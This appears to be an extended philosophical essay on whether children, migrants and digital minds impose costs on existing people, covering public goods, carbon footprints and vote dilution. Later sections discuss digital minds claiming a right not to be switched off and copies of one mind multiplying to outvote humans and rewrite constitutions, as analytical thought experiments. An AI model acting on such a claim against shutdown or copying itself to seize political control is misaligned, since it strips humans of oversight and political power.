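Defenders of public support for families emphasize what newcomers produce. The economist Nancy Folbre argues that parents create a public good, a benefit that its producers cannot easily keep others from enjoying, such as clean air. Employers get productive workers, pensioners live on the younger generation's taxes, and everyone gets law-abiding neighbours. The philosopher Rolf George compared children to capital investments that, being free agents, escape the control of the people who paid for them and "benefit everyone". If parents pay to raise children who benefit everyone, it seems that non-parents should contribute.

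Bou-Habib and Olsaretti, in *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, explain how this argument answers the objection that parents chose to take on the costs of having children. A motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet may have to pay for his own injuries, because his choice would otherwise burden others. Parents, by contrast, are benefiting others if Folbre is right. The argument also does not depend on parenthood being an especially worthy way to live, since it appeals only to benefits that nearly everyone wants.

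The argument rests on the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed. According to this principle, people who benefit from a joint effort should do their part in it. Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, gives the example of volunteers who clear litter from a beach. When the beach is dirty again, the people who enjoyed it ought to help clean it. But a benefit that nobody asked for does not always create an obligation, as in Tomlin's example of the passing hairdresser. Casal and Williams doubt that parents and non-parents share any joint enterprise, and point out that parents seldom have children to benefit strangers.

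*Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* examines a revised argument by Olsaretti that is meant to avoid these doubts. A state could pay larger pensions to parents, whose children fund the system, but most states pool the taxes and pay parents and non-parents alike. Olsaretti calls children "socialized goods" because the state deliberately spreads what they produce, whatever their parents intended. She concludes that a state that shares out the benefits of children must also share out the costs.

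The paper makes two objections. First, children grow old too. If population, taxes and pensions stay constant, each child eventually draws out as much as she paid in, so her parents have added nothing to the pool. A pension system does need a next generation to continue, but private pensions need one too, so this need can't depend on the state's pooling. Second, Olsaretti's principle applies too broadly. Taxpayers who fund benefits for the poor bear a cost because the state requires it, yet nobody thinks the poor must compensate them.

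The first objection is weaker for digital minds. A digital worker need not retire, so it could pay taxes for as long as it ran and might never need a pension. The second objection applies in full, because a firm that pays tax on its minds' output is in the same position as any other taxpayer. George's reasoning also depends on children being free agents. A firm that owns its minds and sells their work keeps the return on its investment, so it has not provided an unpaid service. If the law freed the minds to work for whomever they liked, the firm would be in roughly a parent's position and could use George's argument, though by then it would probably have stopped making minds.

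### Migrants and weapons factories

The public-goods argument faces a further problem if someone else can supply the same goods for less. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti give the example of Australia, where about 254,000 children were born in 1996, and which admitted around 125,000 skilled immigrants in 2014, when those children turned 18. A government that relied more on migrants and less on births would probably save money, because another country has already paid for the migrants' upbringing. George, who opposed this line of thought, asked why anyone should pay for local children who "can be obtained so much more cheaply by import".

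Bou-Habib and Olsaretti think the challenge defeats only the argument that the state should support parents in order to raise the birth rate. The state would still have reason to invest in children whom people will have anyway, and parents might still be owed, in fairness, some return for what they contribute. The same would be true if digital workers were cheaper than migrants. Digital workers could make up for the taxes lost to a lower birth rate, but the children who were born would still need schools.

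Whether fairness requires others to share the costs of children depends on what we compare the parents' contribution with. Parents who have more than the ideal number of children leave everyone else worse off than the best available alternative would. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti reject this comparison because it would imply that a teacher who could have earned more as a lawyer harms everyone by paying less tax. They argue that people have a compelling interest in choosing their occupation and in choosing whether to have children. Others should therefore share the costs of children who leave them better off than they would be without those children, up to some number per family that Bou-Habib and Olsaretti do not specify.

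They accept the stricter comparison for a weapons factory. If the factory makes more weapons than the country needs, the fact that too many weapons are better than none doesn't oblige taxpayers to pay for the surplus. They also think it reasonable to hold producers liable for oversupply when no compelling interest is at stake.

A firm that makes digital minds for sale looks much more like the weapons factory than the family. Suppose humans would have 100 units without AI, 300 with tools, and 250 with digital minds that do the same work but also have claims. The minds leave humans 150 units better off than with no AI, but 50 worse off than with tools. Under the standard applied to the weapons factory, the firm could not ask the public to share the cost of its minds, and it might be held responsible for the 50-unit shortfall. It would have a much better defence if no tool could do the work.

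### A loss or a smaller gain

Olsaretti argues that fair shares are mostly the product of other people's children, because social cooperation needs new generations. This leads to a more fundamental objection to non-parents who complain about newcomers. Suppose that a non-parent would have 5 units if nobody had children, 30 if other people had the number that suited her best, and 28 if they had more than that. She might say that the extra children have cost her 2 units, but Olsaretti would reply that other people's children have brought her 23 and that she has no claim to a larger benefit. If costs are measured against what non-parents would have if nobody had children, hardly any births impose a cost on them, and Parental Provision would permit almost unlimited population growth.

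One doubt about this argument is that it treats all children as one group. A couple whose tenth child lowers everyone's share cannot take credit for what other families' children have produced. The non-parent also works, so she produced part of her 30 units herself. But Olsaretti is surely right that nobody can claim the benefits of a growing society as her own while treating the people who produce them as intruders.

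Her objection doesn't help digital minds until an economy depends on them. What humans own today comes from nature and human work, and the first digital minds will have contributed nothing to it. If they take a share without producing one, existing people lose some of what they have, rather than just gaining less.

The situation would be different once digital minds did most of the work. Suppose that humans would have 100 units on their own but have 400 because of digital minds, and that creating more minds would reduce this to 350. Humans would then be in the position of Olsaretti's non-parent, defending a level of wealth that they had no claim to without the minds. She thinks that seeing parents and non-parents as partners in cooperation could justify sharing the benefits of children, but would usually justify sharing the costs too. Likewise, if humans claimed part of what digital minds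 produce, they would usually have to share the costs of those minds. This argument doesn't apply to an economy that runs on tools, because a new mind can take no credit for what tools have done. The human complaint is therefore strongest at the start, when there are the fewest digital minds and it is uncertain how much they will produce.

### Who owns the gains

Even if digital minds make the world many orders of magnitude richer, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, whether any particular human gets rich depends on who owns what. Suppose that 90 people live on wages of 1 unit each, and 10 others own all the capital and receive 11 units each. Digital workers then raise total output from 200 to 1,000 units, after their running costs, while the human wage falls to 0.1. The 90 workers now earn 9 units between them, and the remaining 991 go to others.

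| | Each worker | Each original owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before digital workers | 1 | 11 |
| Owners keep all 991 units | 0.1 | 99.1 |
| Owners give a tenth of it to the workers | 1.2 | 89.2 |
| All 100 humans own equal shares | 10 | 9.9 |
| Digital minds keep half, and owners give a tenth of the rest to the workers | 0.65 | 44.6 |

If the owners keep everything, nine people in ten lose 90% of their income while output grows fivefold. Those workers suffer an actual loss, not just a smaller gain than they might have had. Yet a 10% tax on the owners, paid to the workers, would leave every worker better off than before, and the owners would still have eight times what they started with.

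In the last row, the digital workers have claims and keep half of the 991 units. The same levy then no longer makes up for the lost wages, and the owners would have to give about a sixth of what remains to bring each human worker back to 1. They could still easily afford it. The human wage is 0.1 in every row after the first, so the workers' ruin in the second row comes from owning none of the hardware. With an equal stake in it, a worker would have nearly 10 units even if nobody hired her. Limiting the number of digital minds would be a roundabout way to help the human workers, unless no government could make the owners share.

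## Emissions, energy and responsibility for what a new being consumes

When wages fall, employers gain what workers lose, but carbon dioxide emissions harm people who get nothing in return. Emissions are therefore a stronger reason to object to newcomers, and some scientists and philosophers have used them to argue for smaller families. Their arguments depend on how much of a person's lifetime emissions they attribute to the parents.

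### How two studies counted a child's emissions

In *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals*, Murtaugh and Schlax (2009) assumed that people are responsible for their descendants' emissions in proportion to how closely they are related. They weighted the emissions of a descendant n generations away by (1/2)ⁿ, so a mother and father are each responsible for half of their child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and an eighth of each great-grandchild's.

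A mother's share of responsibility for each descendant halves with every generation, but if everyone has two children, the number of descendants doubles. For one child, she is responsible for 1/2 of a lifetime's emissions, then 2 × 1/4 for the grandchildren and 4 × 1/8 for the great-grandchildren, so every generation adds another half a lifetime's emissions, without end. The total is finite only if families are smaller than this or emissions per person fall towards zero. Murtaugh and Schlax assumed that fertility would converge to 1.85 children each. At that level, each generation's total is 92.5% of the one before, and the series adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.925), or about 6.7 lifetimes. Their full simulation, which allowed for deaths and the timing of births, gave 470 person-years for each American child, or 5.9 lifetimes.

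Murtaugh and Schlax then multiplied person-years by annual emissions per person. Americans emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide each in 2005, and if that rate never changed, one child would add 9,441 tonnes to a mother's carbon legacy, 5.7 times what she would emit herself. The child would add 562 tonnes if emissions per person instead fell steadily to half a tonne by 2100, and 12,730 tonnes if they rose by half. Murtaugh and Schlax often used the constant rate as their reference because it lay between the other two scenarios, although they thought it was probably unsustainable.

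Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, made this work famous by comparing it with other climate actions open to people in rich countries. They put the saving from having one fewer child at 58.6 tonnes a year, against 2.4 for living without a car, 1.6 for avoiding one return flight across the Atlantic and 0.8 for a plant-based diet. The 58.6 tonnes matches the average of Murtaugh and Schlax's constant-rate totals for the United States, Russia and Japan after each is divided by a parent's life expectancy, which gives about 118, 34 and 24 tonnes a year. This calculation assigns centuries of emissions to one parent's lifetime, so its result is far higher than one person's annual emissions, which averaged only about 16 tonnes in the United States.

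The same division turns the optimistic American total of 562 tonnes into 7 tonnes a year, which is also the American figure Cripps gives in *Why it can be OK to have kids in the climate emergency*. Her figure for France is 1.4 tonnes, less than giving up a car saves.

### Counting the same tonne twice

Suppose two parents and their child each emit 1,000 tonnes over a lifetime, for a total of 3,000. If each parent is also assigned half of the child's emissions, each parent's footprint is 1,500 tonnes. The child's is still 1,000, so the three footprints add up to 4,000. Van Basshuysen and Brandstedt (2018), in their comment on *The climate mitigation gap*, object to this multiple counting and to the omission of futures in which the world reaches net-zero emissions. Pinkert and Sticker, in *Procreation, Footprint and Responsibility for Climate Change*, argue that double counting defeats the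 main purpose of a carbon footprint, which is to measure whether a way of living is sustainable. Wynes and Nicholas (2018), in *Reply to Comment on 'The climate mitigation gap'*, called the criticisms of their method useful.

Murtaugh and Schlax's shares of a child's emissions add up to 100% within any one generation, since each of the four grandparents is assigned a quarter. Adding the parents' shares to the grandparents' and the child's own counts the same emissions more than once.

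Parents can be charged for a child's emissions without those emissions being counted twice. Olsaretti and Trifan compare this to a parent paying for a child's medical insurance. The parent pays the insurer and the insurer pays the hospital, but nobody thinks the family has paid for the operation twice. Similarly, parents could transfer 1,000 tonnes from their own carbon allowances for the child to emit. This would be Parental Provision applied to emissions, and it works only if the child gets no second allowance from everyone else.

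The double-counting objection is about who is responsible for the child's emissions, but those emissions would not have happened if the couple had not had the child. Estimating how much difference many such decisions make requires a climate model.

### How much population changes warming

Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, compared two futures in an extended version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In one, fertility follows United Nations projections and the world population eventually shrinks. In the other, every country with fewer than about two births per woman immediately returns to that level, and the population settles at about 13.5 billion. By 2200 the second world has over 6 billion more people than the first, but it has warmed by 4.25°C instead of 4.17°C. On a much worse emissions path, the second world has warmed by 6.36°C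 and the first by 5.89°C.

The difference is small because populations change slowly. Even in this extreme comparison, the gap between the two populations doesn't exceed 10% until 2080, and by then each person emits much less. Budolfson and colleagues calculate that if emissions per person fall at a rate d and population grows at a rate g, all future emissions add up to E/(d − g), where E is this year's total. With d at 1.8% and g at −0.2%, future emissions equal 50 years' worth at today's rate, about as much as the world has emitted already. If the population stopped shrinking at once, g would be zero and the future total would be about 56 years' worth. Past and future emissions together would rise from about 100 years' worth to 106.

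Budolfson and colleagues also estimate that productivity would be about 3% higher in the larger world by 2100, and over 10% higher by 2200, because more people produce more ideas. Output per head would be lower for the first few decades, though, because children consume before they work. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the Musk Foundation provided part of its funding. Other economists have found larger climate effects. Gregory Casey and Oded Galor, for example, estimated that lower fertility could reduce annual emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues reply that this may be correct, but that emissions in 2100 will probably add little to what has built up by then.

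This reassurance depends on slow growth, so it does not carry over to digital minds. Budolfson and colleagues note that the effect would be much larger if the population's size could jump, and not only its growth rate. Under the formula, raising the growth rate by 0.2 percentage points takes about 50 years to make a population 10% larger. If 10% more people with ordinary emissions appeared tomorrow, all future emissions would rise by 10%. Copying digital minds could cause such a jump while power stations still burned coal and gas. The extra ideas might also arrive sooner, because a copied researcher would not have to grow up first.

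Digital minds, however, use mostly electricity, which engineers already know how to generate without carbon. Brandstedt (2018) points out that once an economy is carbon neutral, the size of its population no longer matters to the climate. He therefore thinks pressing governments to leave fossil fuels in the ground may do more good than having one fewer child. The same reasoning would favour cleaning up the grid over limiting the number of minds that run on it, provided the grid can change as fast as the minds multiply.

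### Is having a child like wasteful consumption?

Even a small contribution to warming can be wrong if it exceeds a fair share. Young (2001), in *Overconsumption and Procreation*, argues that many environmentalists are inconsistent when they condemn waste but approve of having children, because the two choices have similar effects on the environment, are equally voluntary and come from similar desires. In his example, which the University of Colorado's *Is It Morally Wrong to Have Children?* sets out for students, an American couple in their late twenties has about 100 person-years of consumption ahead at average rates. Young sees no relevant difference between a couple that raises this to about 250 by living extravagantly and one that reaches the same total by having children.

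Young attributes all of a child's lifetime impact to the parents, while the philosopher Corey MacIver, as reported by Olsaretti and Trifan, attributes only part of it. MacIver sees no reason to leave procreation out when counting a person's environmental impact, but he holds parents responsible only for emissions that their child cannot avoid while living a decent life, and perhaps for those needed to take a normal part in society. If a grown child emits 10 tonnes a year and could not reasonably get below 3, Young would attribute all 10 tonnes to the parents and MacIver would attribute 3. Sticker and Pinkert mention an estimate along these lines of about 45 tonnes per parent in total, roughly equivalent to one return flight across the Atlantic every four years.

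Olsaretti and Trifan think Young's comparison of parents to "eco-gluttons" combines two separate accusations. On what they call the strict reading, both groups do wrong because they exceed their carbon budgets, the amounts they may emit without taking what others are entitled to. On the lax reading, having a child may be wrong for a different reason, even when the parents stay within their budgets.

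They reject the strict reading because it makes parents bear the burden of something that benefits everyone. Every society needs a new generation to keep its institutions going, so they think everyone's carbon budget should cover some demographic renewal, as it already covers roads and national defence. They suggest this probably allows one child per family.

Suppose four adults have budgets of 100 units each. Pat and Pam live frugally and use 70 each, while Noa and Neil use 200 each. Pat and Pam then have a child, who is also entitled to 100. If the parents must cover this alone, each has a footprint of 120 and exceeds the budget. If all four adults share it equally, Pat and Pam have footprints of 95 and stay within their budgets, while Noa and Neil, at 225, are even further over theirs. The adults share responsibility only for the child's fair budget of 100, so if she grows up to use more,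 she is responsible for the excess.

Olsaretti and Trifan add that people who talk of sustainable carbon budgets already accept something like this. If no one had to leave room for other people's children, the adults alive today could divide all the atmosphere's remaining capacity among themselves. Their case is weaker on the number of children, because they say that some local births must benefit a rich country but don't explain why the number comes to one per family when migrants can supply part of the renewal.

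A developer who makes minds for sale could use this defence only if digital minds came to run essential institutions, and then only for as many minds as those institutions needed.

The lax reading starts from a duty to prevent serious harm when we can do so with little sacrifice. Pat and Pam have stayed within their budgets, but Noa and Neil have not, and somebody may have to make up for the excess. Olsaretti and Trifan think prospective parents are unusually well placed to do so, because they are free not to have a child, the law leaves the decision to them, and by declining they can prevent all the emissions of the child and its descendants without anyone else's help. This reading does not use shares based on family relationship, because we can be responsible for preventing a harm even if others could prevent it too. Olsaretti and Trifan conclude that would-be parents in rich countries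 have a weighty reason to have one fewer child, but leave open whether it amounts to a duty.

How much it matters depends on how many tonnes of emissions there are to prevent. If emissions per person fall as fast as Budolfson and colleagues expect, most of a new person's descendants will emit very little.

### When a creator answers for what a created being uses

A child makes decades of her own decisions between her birth and her emissions as an adult. Her parents can encourage thrift, but they can't decide whether she drives to work at forty or how her country makes its electricity. This is why it seems odd to count her emissions as theirs. MacIver's view suggests a general rule that creators are responsible for what the beings they create cannot avoid using, and that those beings are responsible for the rest.

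This rule makes parents responsible for a small share of their child's emissions, but it makes a developer responsible for a much larger share of a digital mind's. The developer chooses the mind's chips, how fast it thinks, how many hours a day it runs and which power grid supplies it. The mind may be unable to cut its own emissions the way a person can by giving up a car or meat. If it emits 3 tonnes a year and cannot reduce them, the developer is responsible for all 3, while the parents of someone who emits 10 tonnes might also be responsible for 3.

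Suppose the mind later earns money and spends it on extra hardware so that it can think faster. If it could easily have spent the money on something else, it seems fair that the mind should pay, just as a grown child pays for her own flights. But if the developer gave it an overpowering desire for speed, the developer seems much more responsible for the extra electricity. Vallentyne's principle, which makes procreators partly liable for wrongs in proportion to how far they raised the risk, supports the same view.

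Minds with a mild taste for speed fall in between. Parents who take their children on foreign holidays also pass on an expensive taste, and few people would charge them for it. But a developer can run a thousand copies of a mind before releasing it and see what they spend their money on, so it can't claim to be as ignorant as a parent. Its control is still far from complete, since training can produce wants that nobody intended. A developer that goes ahead without knowing what a mind will want risks causing emissions that harm other people, and it should bear some of the responsibility for them.

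The lax argument applies less directly to developers. Olsaretti and Trifan argue that a fertility doctor doesn't share the prospective parents' special reason, because a patient one doctor turns away can go to another. Many developers are in the doctor's position. If one firm declines to make a digital assistant, its customers may buy from a rival, and the emissions will happen anyway. A firm that alone knows how to make a certain kind of mind is more like a parent, at least until it publishes the model for anyone to run. This doesn't excuse a firm that exceeds its own carbon budget, since others' willingness to exceed theirs doesn't enlarge its share.

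More parties could also be held responsible for a digital mind's footprint than for a child's. The developer, the customer who hires the mind, the company that sells the electricity and the mind itself could each report the same 3 tonnes of emissions, for a total of 12. When a mind keeps a shop's accounts, the footprint of the shop or its customers already includes the mind's electricity. If we then count the mind as another consumer, we count that electricity twice, which is the mistake in the carbon-legacy studies.

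### What a digital mind might emit

A mind that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. If the grid emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the mind emits about 3.5 tonnes a year. Humanity emits about 38 billion tonnes a year, or 4.75 tonnes for each of 8 billion people, so this mind would emit about three-quarters as much as the average person and about a fifth as much as an American. Its emissions would also be well above the 2.1 tonnes a year that Wynes and Nicholas cite as each person's budget by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C. The calculation leaves out cooling and making the chips.

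Both numbers could be very different. The table gives tonnes of carbon dioxide per mind per year on three grids: one that runs mostly on nuclear or renewable power (0.05 kilograms per kilowatt-hour), the one in the example, and one that runs mostly on coal (0.9 kilograms per kilowatt-hour).

| Power per mind | Low-carbon grid | Mixed grid | Mostly coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.08 |
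| 100 watts | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 1 kilowatt | 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 10 kilowatts | 4.4 | 35 | 79 |

The largest figure is about 18,000 times the smallest. A single top-end AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt, but the power per mind also depends on how we count minds.

The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures include computing for email, films and bank records, and they don't measure how many digital minds exist, if any. If data centres ran only digital minds, at 1 kilowatt each, the 2024 total would support about 47 million of them and the 2030 total about 108 million. Shiller's median projection for 2050 is 1.3 billion digital minds. Running that many for a year at 1 kilowatt each would take about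 11,400 terawatt-hours, roughly two-fifths of all the electricity the world used in 2024. At 10 watts each, it would take about 114 terawatt-hours, much less than data centres already use.

A digital mind's claim to a carbon budget would impose a claim-based cost, though emissions in themselves are not one. Suppose the world's carbon budget is 16.8 billion tonnes a year, or 2.1 tonnes for each of 8 billion humans. If 8 billion digital minds had equal budgets, each human's would fall to 1.05 tonnes, even if the minds ran on 10 watts each and needed only a thirtieth of what they received. They could sell the rest, and a developer that controlled them could use them to collect allowances. Olsaretti and Trifan leave open whether carbon budgets should be equal or vary with need. Budgets based on need would remove nearly all of the humans' loss, because 8 billion of these minds on the same grid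 would emit 0.28 billion tonnes, less than 2% of the total.

### A mind that nobody may switch off

If a running mind has a claim not to be switched off, its owner cannot simply stop it when power runs short, and the owner's commitment is more like a parent's. At 3.5 tonnes a year, a mind that must run for 50 years will emit 175 tonnes if nothing else changes. If the grid's emissions fall steadily to zero over 25 years, the total is about 44 tonnes. If engineers instead halve the power it needs every three years, it will emit only about 15 tonnes, however long it runs. As with Murtaugh and Schlax's estimates of 9,441 and 562 tonnes, the total depends largely on what is assumed about future emissions.

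A developer can limit this commitment in ways that no parent can. It can move a mind to more efficient hardware, or to a country with cleaner power, although some minds might reasonably want a say in that. It can also slow the mind down. A million minds at 1 kilowatt each draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. If their power use is proportional to their speed, running them at 70% speed during a cold week frees 300 megawatts for heating homes. Each mind would have less experience that week, but it could make up the difference later.

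A mind can perhaps also be paused. Stopping a program and saving its exact state may be closer to anaesthesia than to killing, if someone reliably restarts it. Pausing could still be a serious wrong, because a mind that wakes after five years may find that its friends have moved on and its skills are obsolete, and the firm that promised to restart it may close before doing so. But a stored mind needs almost no electricity. If minds have a claim only against deletion, honouring it adds hardly any emissions, whereas honouring a claim to keep running at full speed would add the whole 3.5 tonnes a year.

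## Diluted votes and political power

A newcomer's vote is entirely a claim-based cost, because nobody owes a vote to software without interests, however much electricity it uses or work it does. Only some digital minds would impose this cost. Young children have interests that matter but can't vote, and a digital mind that understood politics no better than a toddler would have no stronger case for a vote. The hard case is a digital mind that understands politics as well as an adult human does and has to live under the same laws.

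When a new digital mind joins n existing voters, each existing voter's share of the votes falls from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), just as shares of a fixed stock do. Each existing voter's chance of deciding the result usually falls too, by an amount that depends on how the newcomers vote.

### Share of the vote and chance of deciding

The standard estimate of a voter's chance of deciding a two-sided election treats each of the n votes as an independent toss of a fair coin. One vote decides the result only if the others split evenly, and the probability of this is about √(2/(πn)). With a million voters it is about 1 in 1,250, and with 100 million it is about 1 in 12,500. Because the typical margin between the sides grows only with the square root of n, a hundredfold rise in n cuts a voter's share of the vote to a hundredth but her chance of deciding the result only to a tenth.

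Copies of one mind may all vote the same way, in which case the formula doesn't apply. If a million humans vote independently and are each equally likely to choose either side, their margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. A unanimous bloc of 3,000 copies loses only if the humans vote against it by a margin of more than 3,000, or three standard deviations. It therefore wins about 99.9% of the time with 0.3% of the votes.

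| Newcomers added to a million human voters | One human's share of the vote | Her chance of deciding the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 3,000 independent voters | 1 in 1,003,000 | 1 in 1,255 |
| 3,000 copies who vote alike | 1 in 1,003,000 | 1 in 113,000 |
| 2 million independent voters | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 2,170 |
| 2 million copies who vote alike | 1 in 3,000,000 | 0 |

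The 3,000 copies dilute the human voter's share of the vote only as much as 3,000 independent voters would, but they cut her chance of deciding the result by a factor of about 90. If the copies outnumber the humans and always vote the same way, no human vote can change the result.

### How real voters behave

Voters' choices are far from independent of one another. If they were independent, nearly every election with a million voters would end with the two sides within 0.3 percentage points of each other. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) compared this prediction with results from the United States and Europe. Under independence, the winning margin as a percentage should be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. For US presidential results in each state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16, and the powers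 for the other elections they studied were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

Gelman and his co-authors attribute this to local, regional and national swings, since a recession or a scandal can move millions of voters in the same direction. To test this, they removed the swings by adjusting each year's national result to a tie and randomly grouping congressional districts into imaginary states. The best-fitting exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if people vote independently.

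Swings in the human vote make a small bloc much weaker. If they give that vote a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around an even split, the margin among a million voters has a standard deviation of about 60,000 votes. A bloc of 3,000 copies then wins about 52% of the time, and a bloc needs 180,000 copies to win 99.9% of the time. But a single mind that keeps doubling passes 3,000 copies at the twelfth doubling and 180,000 at the eighteenth. If it doubles every day, the swings delay its control of elections by only six days, and its copies outnumber the human voters two days after that.

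Swings also mean that ordinary newcomers reduce a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote by more than the square-root formula implies. Gelman and colleagues find that this chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, just as her share of the vote does.

Humans could respond by forming blocs of their own. In a simple model, Gelman calculates that the best coalition size for its members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 in an electorate of a million. He expects such coalitions to keep forming and breaking up, because members can leave when another arrangement suits them better. Copies may have no reason to leave. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. Copies of a mind that wants to protect forests would all want the same thing, whereas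 if the original wanted to get rich, each copy would want wealth for itself, although the copies might still unite behind a law that paid money to copies.

### Whether births and immigration wrong existing voters

Every child who grows up to vote reduces everyone else's share of the vote, but hardly anyone thinks this wrongs existing voters. The usual explanation is that political equality entitles each person to a vote equal to anyone else's, not to a fixed fraction of all votes. When an electorate grows from one million to two million, each existing voter's share halves, but no one gains more power over them than they have in return. Similarly, men's share of the vote roughly halved when women gained the vote, but men had no right to keep the larger share.

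American law uses the word "dilution" in this comparative sense. *Weightless Votes* (Fishkin, 2012) traces this usage to *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), in which the Supreme Court objected to electoral districts of unequal size because a vote counted for more in some places than in others. *The False Promise of One Person, One Vote* (2003) distinguishes this numerical dilution from qualitative dilution, where votes have equal weight but a voter has less opportunity to elect someone she wants, usually because of how politicians have drawn the boundaries. Births don't cause numerical dilution, but a group that shrinks relative to others may experience something like qualitative dilution.

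A country might have 60% of its people in one community and 40% in another. If couples in the first have two children each and couples in the second have three, the communities will be the same size after one generation, and the second will have a 60% majority after two. This takes about sixty years, and it changes election results only if people keep voting as their grandparents did. Members of the first community may regret the change, but their complaint seems to be that they are losing elections they used to win. A state that limited the second community's births for this reason would be treating that community's children as a threat because of who their parents were.

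Immigration can change an electorate faster than births can, and immigrants arrive as adults with political views. Open Borders (2013), a website that argues for free migration, discusses whether democracy could survive if anyone could move anywhere. Most states avoid the problem by controlling entry and making immigrants wait years for citizenship. They would not place the same limits on their citizens' children. This suggests that voters' interest in keeping their share of the vote is too weak to justify limiting births but may help to justify limiting entry.

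In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, Van Parijs describes an objection to voters who were already citizens. In 1970 a visiting professor in San Diego, annoyed by the conservative retirees moving to Southern California, published "Disfranchise the Old". He complained that there were too many senile voters and argued that a vote should be a share in the continuing fate of the community, where the old have little future. This argument would count against a digital mind whose owner planned to delete it next month, but it would favour a mind that might run for a thousand years over any human. People who want to protect human votes therefore have reason to be wary of it.

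### What a shrinking group can say

The argument for an equal vote is weaker when a group can expect to lose every time. Wodak's *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* describes the orthodox view of political equality as equal opportunity for influence, and members of a permanent minority may say they have no such opportunity. Defenders of the equal vote can reply that opportunities belong to individuals, and that a human outvoted by digital minds still has as much say as each of them because each has one vote.

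That reply would be little comfort to someone who relied on her vote to protect her home. Shulman and Bostrom observe that democratic principles would entitle a huge digital majority to control transfer payments and the system of property rights. Human minorities face a similar danger, and the usual remedy is a constitution that protects some rights from an ordinary majority. But if digital minds make up 99% of voters, they can meet almost any threshold for amending the constitution.

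The speed of the change also matters. A community that becomes a minority over sixty years can make its case to the newcomers, who grow up in the same towns and often marry into it. If digital minds came to outvote humans within a month, the humans would have no time to persuade anyone. This is a stronger reason to slow the arrival of new voters than to give them less than a full vote.

### The right to copy and the right to vote

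Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, describes the conflict as a "Copy or Vote Paradox". An AI announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can refute it. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising certain repeat offenders and called procreation one of the basic civil rights. The AI claims the right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies then ask to be counted for representation in Congress and eventually demand the vote. Calo thinks granting all this would overwhelm the system of government, and he asks whether we should take away the right to copy or the right to vote. He leaves the question open because he is using the case to criticise scholars who discuss only one right of an imagined machine at a time.

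Calo's copies ask for representation before they ask for votes, and their request for representation could cause trouble even if the government refused to let them vote. In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), voters objected to districts with equal numbers of residents but unequal numbers of eligible voters, arguing that a vote counted for less where more people could vote. The Supreme Court ruled that states may draw districts by total population, which includes children and noncitizens.

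If digital minds counted as residents but could not vote, one district of 100,000 might consist entirely of humans while another held 10,000 humans and a data centre running 90,000 digital minds. Each human in the second district would have ten times as much say in choosing a representative as each human in the first. This would be numerical dilution of the first district's votes, and the data centre's owner could choose which district benefited. The United States once had a similar arrangement, when slave states gained seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved, who could not vote.

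In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo imagines an AI that makes 10 million copies of itself every second and asks whether all of them should vote. At that rate, the copies would outnumber humanity in about 13 minutes. He also wonders whether a robot with an adult mind would have to wait 35 years to run for president. A minimum voting age would only delay the problem. If copies had to wait 18 years to vote, someone could make them now and have a majority in 18 years.

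### Equals or manufactured votes

Calo's AI simply wants to reproduce, but a creator might make minds to win an election. A party could test a digital mind on thousands of political questions to check that it always took the party's side, then run a million copies. Parents often want their children to share their politics, but they cannot test a child's opinions before having her, and many children grow up to disagree with them.

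Existing voters would have a different complaint about the million minds from the one they might have about births. Wodak reports that the philosopher Harry Brighouse imagined a kindly dictator who makes everyone materially equal, and argued that people with less political influence than the dictator are still treated unequally. Someone who can produce a million reliable votes has far more influence than a neighbour with one vote. The neighbour can object to this inequality without claiming a right to any fixed fraction of the vote.

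The copies might answer that their opinions are their own, since they have reasons for them and can defend them, and that nobody disqualifies a human voter for having had a strict upbringing. This defends the copies well, but it doesn't excuse the creator, who chose which opinions would have a million supporters. The defense also becomes stronger as the minds become less predictable. If a firm made a million minds whose politics varied as much as human politics do, existing voters would be sharing power with equals, and would have no more reason to complain than they have about other people's children gaining the vote.

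Many cases would fall between the two. A digital mind might copy itself for company rather than to win an election, yet the copies might vote the same way for years. A firm that made polite, hard-working assistants might find that they all supported the same tax policy, although nobody had intended it. Existing voters would have little reason to accuse the creator of bad faith, but the votes would affect the result just as much as if someone had planned it.

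### Sharing one vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a way around Calo's choice. If humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, they argue, countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Under one possible change, the creator would have to share a single vote with the copies. If one mind made 511 copies, each of the 512 would have 1/512 of a vote, and every other voter's share would stay the same.

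This is Parental Provision applied to votes, and it is harsher than the version for resources because a parent can earn more money to support a child but can't earn a second vote. Under the same rule, a human family of two parents and three adult children would share two votes, which almost nobody would accept. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that the rule doesn't discriminate against machines, since it would apply to anyone able to make duplicates at will, including humans. But it would still leave each copy with a tiny fraction of a vote because of something its original did.

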